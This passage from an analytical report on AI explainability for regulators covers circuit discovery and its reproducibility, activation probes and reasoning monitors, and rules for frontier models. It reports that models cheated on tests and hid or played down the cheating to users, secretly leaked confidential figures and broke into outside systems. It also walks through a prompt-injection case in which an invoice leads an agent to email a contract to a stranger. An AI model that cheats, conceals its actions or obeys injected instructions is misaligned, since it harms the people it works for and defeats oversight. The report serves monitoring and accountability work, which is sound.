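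The assistant's supplier may also refuse to reveal how it trained the model. In a UK survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Japan's rules accept validation based on the best available information, but the UAE's rules deem a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. Taken literally, that would rule out every commercial language model. The US agencies are revising their guidance on suppliers, but according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), they were still collecting comments in November.

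The bank can still measure how well the assistant performs a narrow task. It could take 200 pay slips with known incomes, give each one to the assistant ten times, and count both the wrong answers and the pay slips that produced more than one answer. This is effectively outcomes analysis. This test would be much harder for questions about lending policy, where two different answers may both be acceptable.

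The American exclusion also matters less if the assistant's output feeds the credit model. Suppose the assistant misreads an income of $42,000 as $24,000 and the credit model refuses the loan. The credit model has worked as designed, and a letter citing low income describes its calculation correctly. But input quality is part of a model's inherent risk under SR 26-2, so the credit model's validators have good reason to test the assistant's readings, even though the assistant is outside the guidance.

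## Circuit analysis offered as regulatory evidence

Nobody can read a language model's parameters the way a validator reads the weights of a logistic regression. Circuit discovery, the best-developed technique in mechanistic interpretability, is a search for the internal connections behind a given behaviour. If it were reliable, a provider could use the result to describe its system's general logic, as Annex IV of the AI Act requires.

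### How researchers find a circuit

The standard example uses GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 156 components in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between words, and one MLP block, which transforms the information held at each word.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how this model supplies the missing last word of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and similar sentences. The right answer here is Mary, the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time. The search for a circuit goes roughly as follows:

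1. **Choose a behaviour and a way to measure it.** Wang and colleagues used the difference in log-probability between the two names. It averaged 3.56, which makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.
2. **Divide the model into parts.** These can be heads and MLP blocks, or something finer, such as single neurons.
3. **Alter one connection.** The researchers run the model on a second sentence with three unrelated names, record what one head sends to the output, and insert that signal into the run on the original sentence.
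4. **Measure the effect.** If Mary's lead shrinks a lot, the connection was carrying information that the task needs.
5. **Keep the connections that matter.** The researchers then work backwards to find what feeds them.

Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in seven groups. The three main groups carry out a procedure that is easy to follow. One detects that John has appeared twice, another stops the model from copying John, and the last copies the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues also found backup heads, which copy the name only when the usual heads are switched off. An analyst who removes one part at a time can therefore underestimate the importance of a part that has a substitute.

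Doing this by hand is slow, so Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for connections in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their program starts at the output and tries deleting each connection in turn. If the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold, the program makes the deletion permanent. On a task about dates, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. However, the results depended heavily on which altered sentences the program used, and in one experiment even on the order in which it tried the connections.

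Some of these settings have no correct value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes two ways to switch off a connection in the Mary and John task: setting its signal to zero, or replacing it with the average over similar sentences. Zeroing also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the parts that work this out. Averaging keeps that information, so the circuit only needs the parts that choose between names. Both methods are reasonable, but they measure slightly different things.

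### Would two analysts file the same statement?

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested what this freedom would mean for a regulator by asking whether two competent analysts would file the same Annex IV statement if they examined the same model with the same software, each using settings from a published implementation. The SHAP study by Hwang and colleagues has a similar title but is separate.

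Mahale used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, and fixed the analysis plan before the main experiment. The plan varied seven choices: the discovery method, the way of switching connections off, the altered sentences, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt format and the random sample of prompts. One of the seven discovery methods crashed on the software's own standard task. The other six methods gave 15,840 combinations of choices, called specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, which left 7,561.

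A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a human overseer might receive. Each statement recorded whether the circuit lay mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, based on the number of components it involved. The table shows how often each of the nine possible statements occurred.

| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | All sizes |
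| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

The most common statement was that the behaviour was in early layers, and the second most common was that it was in late layers. Mahale considers this a contradiction. Circuit size partly explains the difference, because the early-layer circuits were mostly large and the late-layer ones mostly small. A small circuit near the output could be one end of a larger circuit that starts much earlier, but a regulator who received only one of the two statements could not know that.

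### The flip rate and the test for filing

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications picked at random produce different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of filings, n is the number that make a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose ten analysts file, and four make one statement, three make another and the remaining three make a third. The sum is 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 24, and N(N − 1) is 10 × 9 = 90. The flip rate is 1 − 24/90, or about 0.73, so 33 of the 45 possible pairs of analysts disagree.

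The study's own result was almost the same, at 73.2 per cent. It would have been about 89 per cent with nine equally common statements.

Mahale also proposes a test for whether evidence is fit to file. The most common statement must cover at least 1 − α of the specifications, where α is the share of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. Tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent would therefore require coverage of 95, 90 and 80 per cent, but the most common statement covered 41.1 per cent. Simpler statements did better but still failed. The simplest statement for an affected person had only two possible versions, and the more common one covered 72.9 per cent.

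An organisation that used this test would list every setting a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. It would then report the most common statement's share, the flip rate and the number of discarded specifications. The test is fairly practical because the regulator would not have to decide which settings are correct. However, a provider could raise its score by listing only settings that agree, so a regulator or standards body would probably need to write the list itself.

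### What the controls leave standing

Mahale then checked whether a standard could fix the problem by prescribing one of the choices, and how much of the disagreement came from circuit size.

| Control | Pairs of statements that still differ |
| --- | --- |
| None | 73.2% |
| Everyone uses the same random sample | 73.1% |
| Everyone switches connections off in the same way | 70.1% |
| Everyone uses the same metric | 59.4% |
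| The statement leaves out circuit size | 57.3% |
| The statement leaves out size, and only circuits of equal size are compared | 27.1% |
| Random circuits under the same two size controls | 38.2% |

Prescribing the metric helps more than the other prescriptions, but more than half of the pairs still differ. Comparing circuits of equal size reduces that share much more, to 27.1 per cent, which is a better estimate of how often analysts would disagree about where in the model the behaviour is located. This is still above the 20 per cent limit Mahale set in advance.

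At equal sizes, circuits discovered by the technique produced steadier statements than random ones, so they carry information about the model. Without the size control, random circuits look steadier, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component and therefore always produces the same statement.

Circuits that explain very little can pass the test for filing. Among discovered circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, every specification produced the same statement. A provider that filed only circuits of that size would therefore get full marks, even though 10,000 connections are nearly a third of the model. Good evidence requires agreement between analysts, but analysts will always agree on a statement that is vague enough.

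The discards also affect the headline flip rate. The threshold rule rejected 52.3 per cent of specifications overall. It rejected 78 per cent of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone, and almost none of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's performance drops without the circuit. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52 per cent of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25 per cent. A different rule could have produced a noticeably different flip rate.

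Mahale's program records where a circuit is and how big it is, but not what its parts do. Two analysts who disagreed about the layers might both have written that the model finds the repeated name and outputs the other one. That would describe the "general logic" better than a list of layers, but the study did not test whether analysts would agree on it.

Finally, the study tested one small model on one task. Mahale had planned to repeat it on Pythia-160m, which has a different design, but had not done so when the paper came out in August.

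### Different circuits, same behaviour?

The disagreement may be harmless. If a model has several routes to the same answer, two analysts may find different ones and both be right. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence that this happens in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using a task in which the model must repeat a sequence of words. For each model, they kept the discovery settings fixed and varied only the words, drawing them from common or rare vocabulary.

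Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. Between repeated runs on the same kind of words, overlap fell from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. Yet a circuit from one run was about as accurate on another run's test data as on its own. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the five vocabulary conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

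Mahale tested this objection by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same sentences right. They agreed on 60 per cent of sentences, which sounds moderately good. But two unrelated circuits that are each right 70 per cent of the time will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

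Mahale's circuits were similarly accurate but not correct on the same sentences, so they were not interchangeable. Their kappa was 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

That answers the objection for Mahale's circuits, but it does not refute Bayat Makou and colleagues. In their four larger models, every circuit recovered at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. Mahale's collection includes tiny circuits that picked the right name about 51 per cent of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing between two names. Circuits that cannot do the task will naturally fail on different sentences. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for large circuits with 95 per cent accuracy, so weak circuits do not fully explain the low agreement. But at that accuracy the circuits gave different answers on only about 8 per cent of sentences, and a regulator might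 not care which sentences those were.

Even if two circuits are equivalent, a provider that files one of them as the only explanation for its system's behaviour claims too much. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. In their experiments, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

### Larger models

Commercial language models are far larger than GPT-2 small, and the evidence so far suggests that circuits become less reproducible as models grow. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) compared GPT-2 small with two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, and found the Llama circuits less stable. When they changed the settings on one Llama model, the overlap with a typical circuit sometimes fell below 0.1. They tentatively suggest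 calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 random resamplings of the data. The average across their models and tasks was 0.56.

Fixed settings can give much more consistent results. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent living things, reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 between three runs with different random seeds and examples. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits from Gemma 2, a model with two billion parameters, to build adjustments that reduce unwanted behaviour. The circuits from two samples overlapped by only 0.58 to 0.77, but the adjustments built from them were nearly identical and worked about equally well. A standard that prescribed the whole procedure might therefore make filings repeatable, but it would hide the disagreement between methods without settling which is right.

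*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measures how much circuit discovery methods disagree, using five models with two to four billion parameters and six tasks, including addition and school science questions. Two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 average overlap between one method's circuits for two different tasks.

They also found a problem that a reproducibility test would miss. When they built circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks, about 89 per cent of a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. But switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. The circuits were consistent because they largely contained general machinery that every task uses. When they built circuits from single neurons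 instead, switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points more than switching off another's, but only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples.

A provider can describe a circuit in terms of heads and blocks or in terms of neurons, and both options have drawbacks. A description of heads and blocks could be repeatable but fit a different task, such as addition, as well as it fits the system's actual job. A description of neurons would be more specific, but it might apply to one applicant and not the next.

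### Proposals for auditing the findings

Interpretability researchers have noticed that outsiders have no good way to check their claims. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) cites two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of how the same kind of small network learned a mathematical operation. A third paper later showed that both accounts were partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

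In June 2026, they called for three things:

- **Continuous reviewing:** a public platform where researchers post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that would not fill a paper of their own.
- **Shared guidelines:** minimum checks that the community drafts and revises, such as running a method on a random model to confirm that it finds nothing there.
- **Source-based auditing:** a record of the experiments and assumptions behind each claim, so that users receive a warning if one of them turns out to be false.

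These proposals cover some of what Mahale's test leaves out. A check against random models or circuits would catch a statement that is consistent only because it is vague. Source-based auditing would also suit documentation that a provider must keep for ten years, because researchers may well discredit the method behind it in that time.

But the proposals from Lan and colleagues are at too early a stage for a standards body to cite yet. They do not set out specific guidelines, have not yet recruited users for the platform, and advise against trusting any audit system until people have tested and refined it. They also acknowledge that exhaustive checks may take too many resources for the largest models. Mahale's test is narrower, but it is ready to use.

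### Judging an explanation by what people can do with it

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge interpretability work by whether it leads someone to make a useful decision they would not have made otherwise. They rate work on how concrete the proposed action is and how well experiments support it.

Much of the field does poorly by this measure. At a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8 per cent of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues blame small models, simplified tasks and an academic culture that rewards new methods more than working applications. Most methods also need full access to the model's parameters, and a bank that buys its assistant from a supplier usually lacks that access. Orgad and colleagues also note that simpler techniques, such as rewriting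 the prompt, often control a model's behaviour better than methods based on its internals.

They give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of a finding that does not help a developer fix a fault. The statements in Mahale's study have the same weakness. Even if all 7,561 specifications had agreed on "early layers, distributed", a market surveillance authority would not have known what to do with this perfectly reproducible evidence.

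A circuit analysis can also be useful without being fully reproducible. The *CircuitSteer* adjustments worked reliably even though the circuits behind them varied. In a filing, the list of exact connections would have changed from one sample to the next, but the reported effect of the adjustment would have stayed much the same.

Lan and colleagues anticipate the argument that practical success is enough. They reply that someone still has to define success, and that a method may do well on one benchmark but fail in real use. That is fair, but agreeing on what counts as success for a particular fault is easier than agreeing on the one correct circuit.

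Suppose the company's agent screens job applications and scores women lower. Engineers trace this to a few components and give the agent 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, once before switching those components off and once after. They could file the number of pairs scored differently in each run, along with a check that the agent still reads qualifications correctly. That check is important because components that matter for one task often matter for others, as Li and Subramani found. An auditor could repeat the CV test and the qualifications check without judging whether the engineers had found the right circuit.

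## Monitoring of deployed language models with probes and stated reasoning

AI developers already use interpretability methods in live products, but mostly to detect misuse. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have built detectors that monitor a language model's internal activity while it runs, and OpenAI also monitors the reasoning its models write out. A detector only has to be accurate enough to be worth acting on, which is easier than producing the evidence a regulator would need from circuit discovery.

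### Ordinary defences

Developers can do much of the work of securing a language-model application without looking inside the model. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks of such applications, with countermeasures for each. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, describes the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. A security team can use ATLAS to write its threat model and OWASP's list to choose defences.

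For the company's agent, which reads email and pays invoices, the defences might be:

- **Input filter:** check incoming text, such as a supplier's invoice, for instructions aimed at the agent.
- **Output filter:** check what the agent is about to send for contracts, passwords or personal data.
- **Tool permissions:** let the agent draft a message to a new address, but require a person to send it.
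- **Logs and alerts:** record every prompt, tool call and result, and notify staff of unusual patterns.

Prompt injection comes first on OWASP's 2025 list. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to language models' inability to reliably separate trusted instructions from other text they read. The paper cites a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attacks on a GPT-4 agent succeeded about a quarter of the time. Newer models are much more resistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79 per cent of attacks hidden in outside content. Tool permissions limit the damage from attacks that succeed.

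A filter can be a list of forbidden patterns or a second language model that reads the text. The second model handles context better but is expensive. Checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes the common alternative of fitting a small classifier to the internal activity of the model already running.

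### How an activation probe works

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes some of these numbers as its input. A developer builds one as follows:

1. **Collect examples.** People or another AI system label texts as harmful or harmless.
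2. **Record the activations.** The developer runs the model on each text and saves the activations from one or more layers.
3. **Fit a classifier.** The simplest kind is a logistic regression, with the activations in place of facts about an applicant.
4. **Set a threshold.** The developer scores a separate set of harmless texts. To allow false alarms on 0.1 per cent of 10,000 such texts, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score.
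5. **Escalate.** In live use, any text that scores above the threshold goes to a more careful check, or the system blocks it.

Suppose a probe used only two activations, with weights of 1.5 and −0.8 and a constant of −1. A request with activations of 2.0 and 0.5 would get a total of 3.0 − 0.4 − 1 = 1.6, which converts to a score of 0.83. With a threshold of 0.80, the system would escalate the request.

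Probes add little computation because they use activations the model already has to calculate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

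Researchers originally used probes to study models. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that probes increasingly serve as control tools, and that deployed safeguards sometimes use the same design under names such as moderation or monitoring. The software is becoming available outside the largest laboratories. For example, Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, presents an open-source library that runs probes inside live systems. An inline probe can stop a request before the next token, while a background probe only observes and does not delay the response. The operator of an inline probe must also decide whether the system lets a request continue unchecked or blocks it when the probe takes too long. Blocking is safer, but it means that a slow probe can interrupt the service for everyone.

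### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 90 per cent of harmful requests and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million requests, the results would be:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Alerts | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |

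Only 90 of the 1,090 alerts, or about 8 per cent, are correct. Catching every harmful request would raise this share only to 9 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to 47 per cent. Developers therefore have good reason to concentrate on reducing false alarms.

A rate that low is hard to confirm in a test. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Some raised no false alarms, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for their false-alarm rate still extends to 0.12 per cent. If harmful sessions were as rare as in the example, a detector with no false alarms in this test could still be wrong in more than nine out of ten alerts.

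A second check can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose a slower classifier reviews the 1,090 alerts and confirms 95 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. About 86 correct alerts and 10 false ones would remain, so about 90 per cent would be correct. The system would miss a few more harmful requests, but it would run the slower classifier on only about one request in 900.

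This calculation assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. If both wrongly flagged the same innocent security question, the second check would help less. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that using a probe as one of the detectors makes their mistakes more independent. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with those of a separate language-model classifier than two such classifiers' scores were with each other.

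### Results from four developers

Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Reflection AI have each published results for their own language model. Kramár and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's probes, Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's, and Alfano and colleagues describe Reflection AI's. OpenAI's results are in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Developer | What the probe looks for | Main results | Use |
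| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Prompts that seek help with cyberattacks | Weighted error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost | The research informed probes now live in Gemini |
| Anthropic | Exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Probe escalated 5.5% of traffic; whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal | One-month shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |
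| OpenAI | High-risk content in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of biology cases and 80.6% of cyber cases in a hard test | In production on two GPT-5.6 models from July 2026 |
| Reflection AI | Harmful cyber requests and assistance | Caught 93.1% of harmful passages; slowed output by as little as 0.6% | Tested in software for serving models |

Google DeepMind's weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense when attacks are rare, but the combined figure doesn't show how many attacks the probe missed. The selected probe missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several messages and 42 per cent of those that another language model had rewritten as stories, compared with 14 and 21 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe also raised false alarms on 0.7 per cent of short, ordinary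 prompts. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, only about 1 per cent of its alerts would be correct, so it would need a second stage to check them. When the probe passed the 8 per cent of prompts it classified least confidently to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either had alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Basic probes also struggled with long prompts. They average their scores over all tokens, so one harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of words of harmless code hardly changes the result. In Google DeepMind's tests, such a probe missed 99 per cent of attacks in long prompts. The selected probe, which was trained only on short prompts, averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3 per cent of the attacks.

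The clearest gain from Anthropic's new system is that it needs 3.5 per cent of the computing that the previous generation of classifiers did. The improvement in refusals is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), but the older figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and represents about 19 extra refusals. Their own table gives 0.073 per cent for the previous generation, and 0.038 and 0.036 per cent for two intermediate designs, both lower than the final system's rate.

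By Anthropic's figures, the probe would escalate about 55,000 of every million exchanges, and the whole system would flag about 500 for refusal. The share of those flags that are correct depends on the base rate of harmful exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of the 500 flags could be correct. The paper does not report how common harmful exchanges were in the traffic, so the actual share could be much higher or lower.

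Reflection AI's probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, while a large language model that read the text caught 72.7 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the probe also flagged more harmless passages (10.8 per cent, against 7.2 per cent) and was trained on more than a million labelled passages, while the language model worked from a written policy. On short, isolated requests, language models did better than the probe when the test allowed few false alarms.

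In OpenAI's system, an alert from a probe pauses the text the user is receiving while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is not, the text continues. OpenAI's figures are for the whole two-stage monitor on deliberately difficult cases, so they do not show how well the probes perform alone. The results table also gives no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot use it to calculate what share of alerts is correct. False alarms matter to users because OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that its monitoring repeatedly flags.

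### Updates and access

A probe depends on the exact model it was built for. OpenAI trains its classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that earlier research had not systematically tested whether a probe stays reliable after routine changes to the model, such as fine-tuning or storing its numbers less precisely. In June 2026, NIST announced a paper on the limits of fixed safeguards.

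Like circuit analysis, a probe needs access to the model's internals, which a bank usually lacks if it buys its assistant from a supplier. The bank could still ask the supplier whether it retested its probes after the latest update and how many false alarms they raise on questions about lending.

### Detecting a property without explaining an output

A linear probe has the same formula as the logistic regression that scored application 5517, but people can't interpret it in the same way because its inputs are activations, which have no names. Reflection AI's probe receives 5,120 activations for every token. A list of the activations that raised the score most would mean nothing to the user whose request the system blocked, and very little to an engineer.

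A probe can work as a detector without explaining the model's output, because training selects whatever pattern best separates the labelled examples, whether or not the model uses it to produce that output. If nearly all the harmful examples mention passwords, for instance, the probe might learn to detect discussion of passwords. It would then do well on similar tests even if passwords had nothing to do with why the model answered as it did. To explain the output, researchers would have to alter the pattern inside the model and see whether the output changed, or run an equivalent test.

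An alert and an output also need separate explanations. OpenAI's second-stage monitor assigns a response to a category in its list of threats, such as a type of cyberattack. That category could help explain to a user why the system blocked the response, but not why the model had begun to write it.

A probe can still help an investigator by showing where to look. Reflection AI labelled individual passages instead of whole conversations, so that the probe would react to the harmful part. In 2,828 conversations with harmful content, its first alert came:

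- in the first harmful passage in 1,586 conversations (56 per cent)
- in a later passage in 795 (28 per cent)
- in an earlier passage in 279 (10 per cent)
- not at all in 168 (6 per cent)

Some of the early alerts may have been right, because the researchers found that many flagged passages labeled harmless seemed to contain harmful content.

A probe trained to detect prompt injection might flag a hidden sentence in the invoice read by the agent that emailed a contract to a stranger. Staff would then have a good first cause to investigate. But the alert would show only that the model's internal activity at that point resembled its activity on other injected instructions. The agent might have ignored the sentence and sent the contract to the wrong person because it had confused two contacts.

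Some researchers are trying to get explanations directly from activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language-model modules together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. The description is more informative than a score, and researchers can measure how accurate the reconstruction is. However, a description can preserve information that the model never used, so a good reconstruction does not prove that the description explains the output. Similar tools that answer questions about activations can also be vague or invent details.

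### Monitoring what models write before they answer

Developers use a model's stated reasoning mainly for detection, although it can look like a ready-made explanation. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it became the first leading developer to say explicitly that it monitored this text in production, according to AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025). With GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, it extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model calls tools. The monitor receives the inputs, stated reasoning, tool calls and outputs.

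A model's stated reasoning can reveal what its messages to users leave out. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets to see how it would act when it had an incentive to cheat. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, the model often played down or failed to mention cheating in its messages to users, while its reasoning described the same strategies as cheating. In separate tests, monitors that read the reasoning were much more reliable than monitors that saw only actions, especially when they had the full text instead of a summary. A company that keeps only the agent's final messages would therefore lose some of its best evidence.

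### How often stated reasoning omits an influence

To measure omissions in a model's stated reasoning, researchers can ask it the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the hint.

Anthropic researchers ran this kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In about 25 per cent of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint it had used, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about 39 per cent. Both models are now well behind the best ones, so these percentages may not apply to current systems.

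OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra ask a slightly different question. A second language model reads Astra's reasoning and has to work out something about its behaviour, for example:

- whether a change to the task, such as an added hint, influenced the answer
- which steps Astra took to solve a problem with few possible solutions
- whether Astra cheated on a programming task

The score depends on both the share of true cases that the monitor flags and the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. Both shares are needed because a monitor that flagged every case would catch all the true ones and still be useless.

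Astra's reasoning scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to shorter reasoning, which is sometimes empty and often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. Much of the gap closed when both models wrote at greater length. Operators who choose a lower reasoning setting to save time or money may therefore get less evidence for their logs.

On a few tests the gap remained even when the texts were equally long. In one set of health questions, a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning appeared independent of the change. Yet Astra's final answers to these questions mentioned the change more often than Sol's did. The faithfulness of reasoning and the faithfulness of answers can thus change separately, so a test of one is not a good substitute for a test of the other.

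OpenAI reports detection scores, not the percentage of influences that the reasoning omitted, so Astra's results cannot be compared with the 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They do show that a newer model's reasoning isn't necessarily more informative. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that the release started a debate among safety researchers, and that OpenAI's chief scientist warned against a race into "unmonitorability".

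### Useful for monitoring, but not necessarily faithful

Reasoning is monitorable if a reader can learn from it what they need to know about the model's behaviour. Monitorable reasoning is often, but not always, faithful.

Suppose that, before emailing the contract, the company's agent wrote: "The supplier needs a copy of the contract at its new address." A monitor could block the email based on this sentence, because it reveals a plan to send a confidential file to an unknown recipient. The sentence would be just as useful to the monitor if the real cause was the hidden instruction in the invoice. But it would then be a misleading explanation, and staff who believed it might update the supplier's address instead of reporting an attack.

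Reasoning can also be accurate but too brief to help. If the agent wrote only "Following the instruction in the document", that might correctly identify the cause of its action, but a monitor with no other information could not determine whether the instruction was to pay a bill or to leak a file.

A better monitoring score does not always mean a better explanation. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra and Sol both secretly passed on confidential figures while doing another task. A monitor with access only to their actions caught Astra more often because Astra hid the figures less skilfully, not because it disclosed more.

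To learn the cause, the company's staff would still have to rerun the task several times with and without the hidden sentence. If the agent sent the contract only when the sentence was there, the sentence was almost certainly the cause, even if the agent's reasoning mentioned only the supplier's new address every time.

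## Rules for the most capable models and the 2026 test incidents

Some rules apply to the most capable AI models regardless of how they are used. These rules mainly aim to prevent disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. They require developers to test and secure their models, but require little explanation of a model's behaviour until something has gone wrong. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's investigation gives a good idea of how much work it takes to explain a model's behaviour after such an incident.

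### Three sets of rules

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a Safety and Security chapter for models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as the bank's loan model. The Code is voluntary. A developer that signs it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence.

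California's SB 53 (2025) covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same thresholds and much of the same wording.

| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
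| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | Assess systemic risks before release and throughout the model's life | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and summarise the results for each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" |
| Security | Add safety or security measures if the risks are not acceptable | Describe how the company protects unreleased model weights | The same |
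| Incident reporting | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Understanding of the model's internals | No separate duty in the incident rules, but a root cause analysis after a serious incident | None | None |

The American rules on frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports neither require nor encourage interpretability, so a developer could comply with all of them without examining a model's activations.

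The Code leaves more room for interpretability. Signatories must carry out "model evaluations", which the Code describes as a range of methods for assessing systemic risks, so a developer could include interpretability tests among them. Signatories also recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, so if interpretability became standard in safety testing, a regulator could argue that a developer who left it out had fallen short. This would be hard to argue today because analysts' findings about circuits can differ so much.

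The Code's rules on serious incidents contain its clearest demand for an explanation. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items that a developer must report. The eighth is a root cause analysis, which must describe the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". These factors include the inputs and any failure of the developer's safety measures.

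### What the records established

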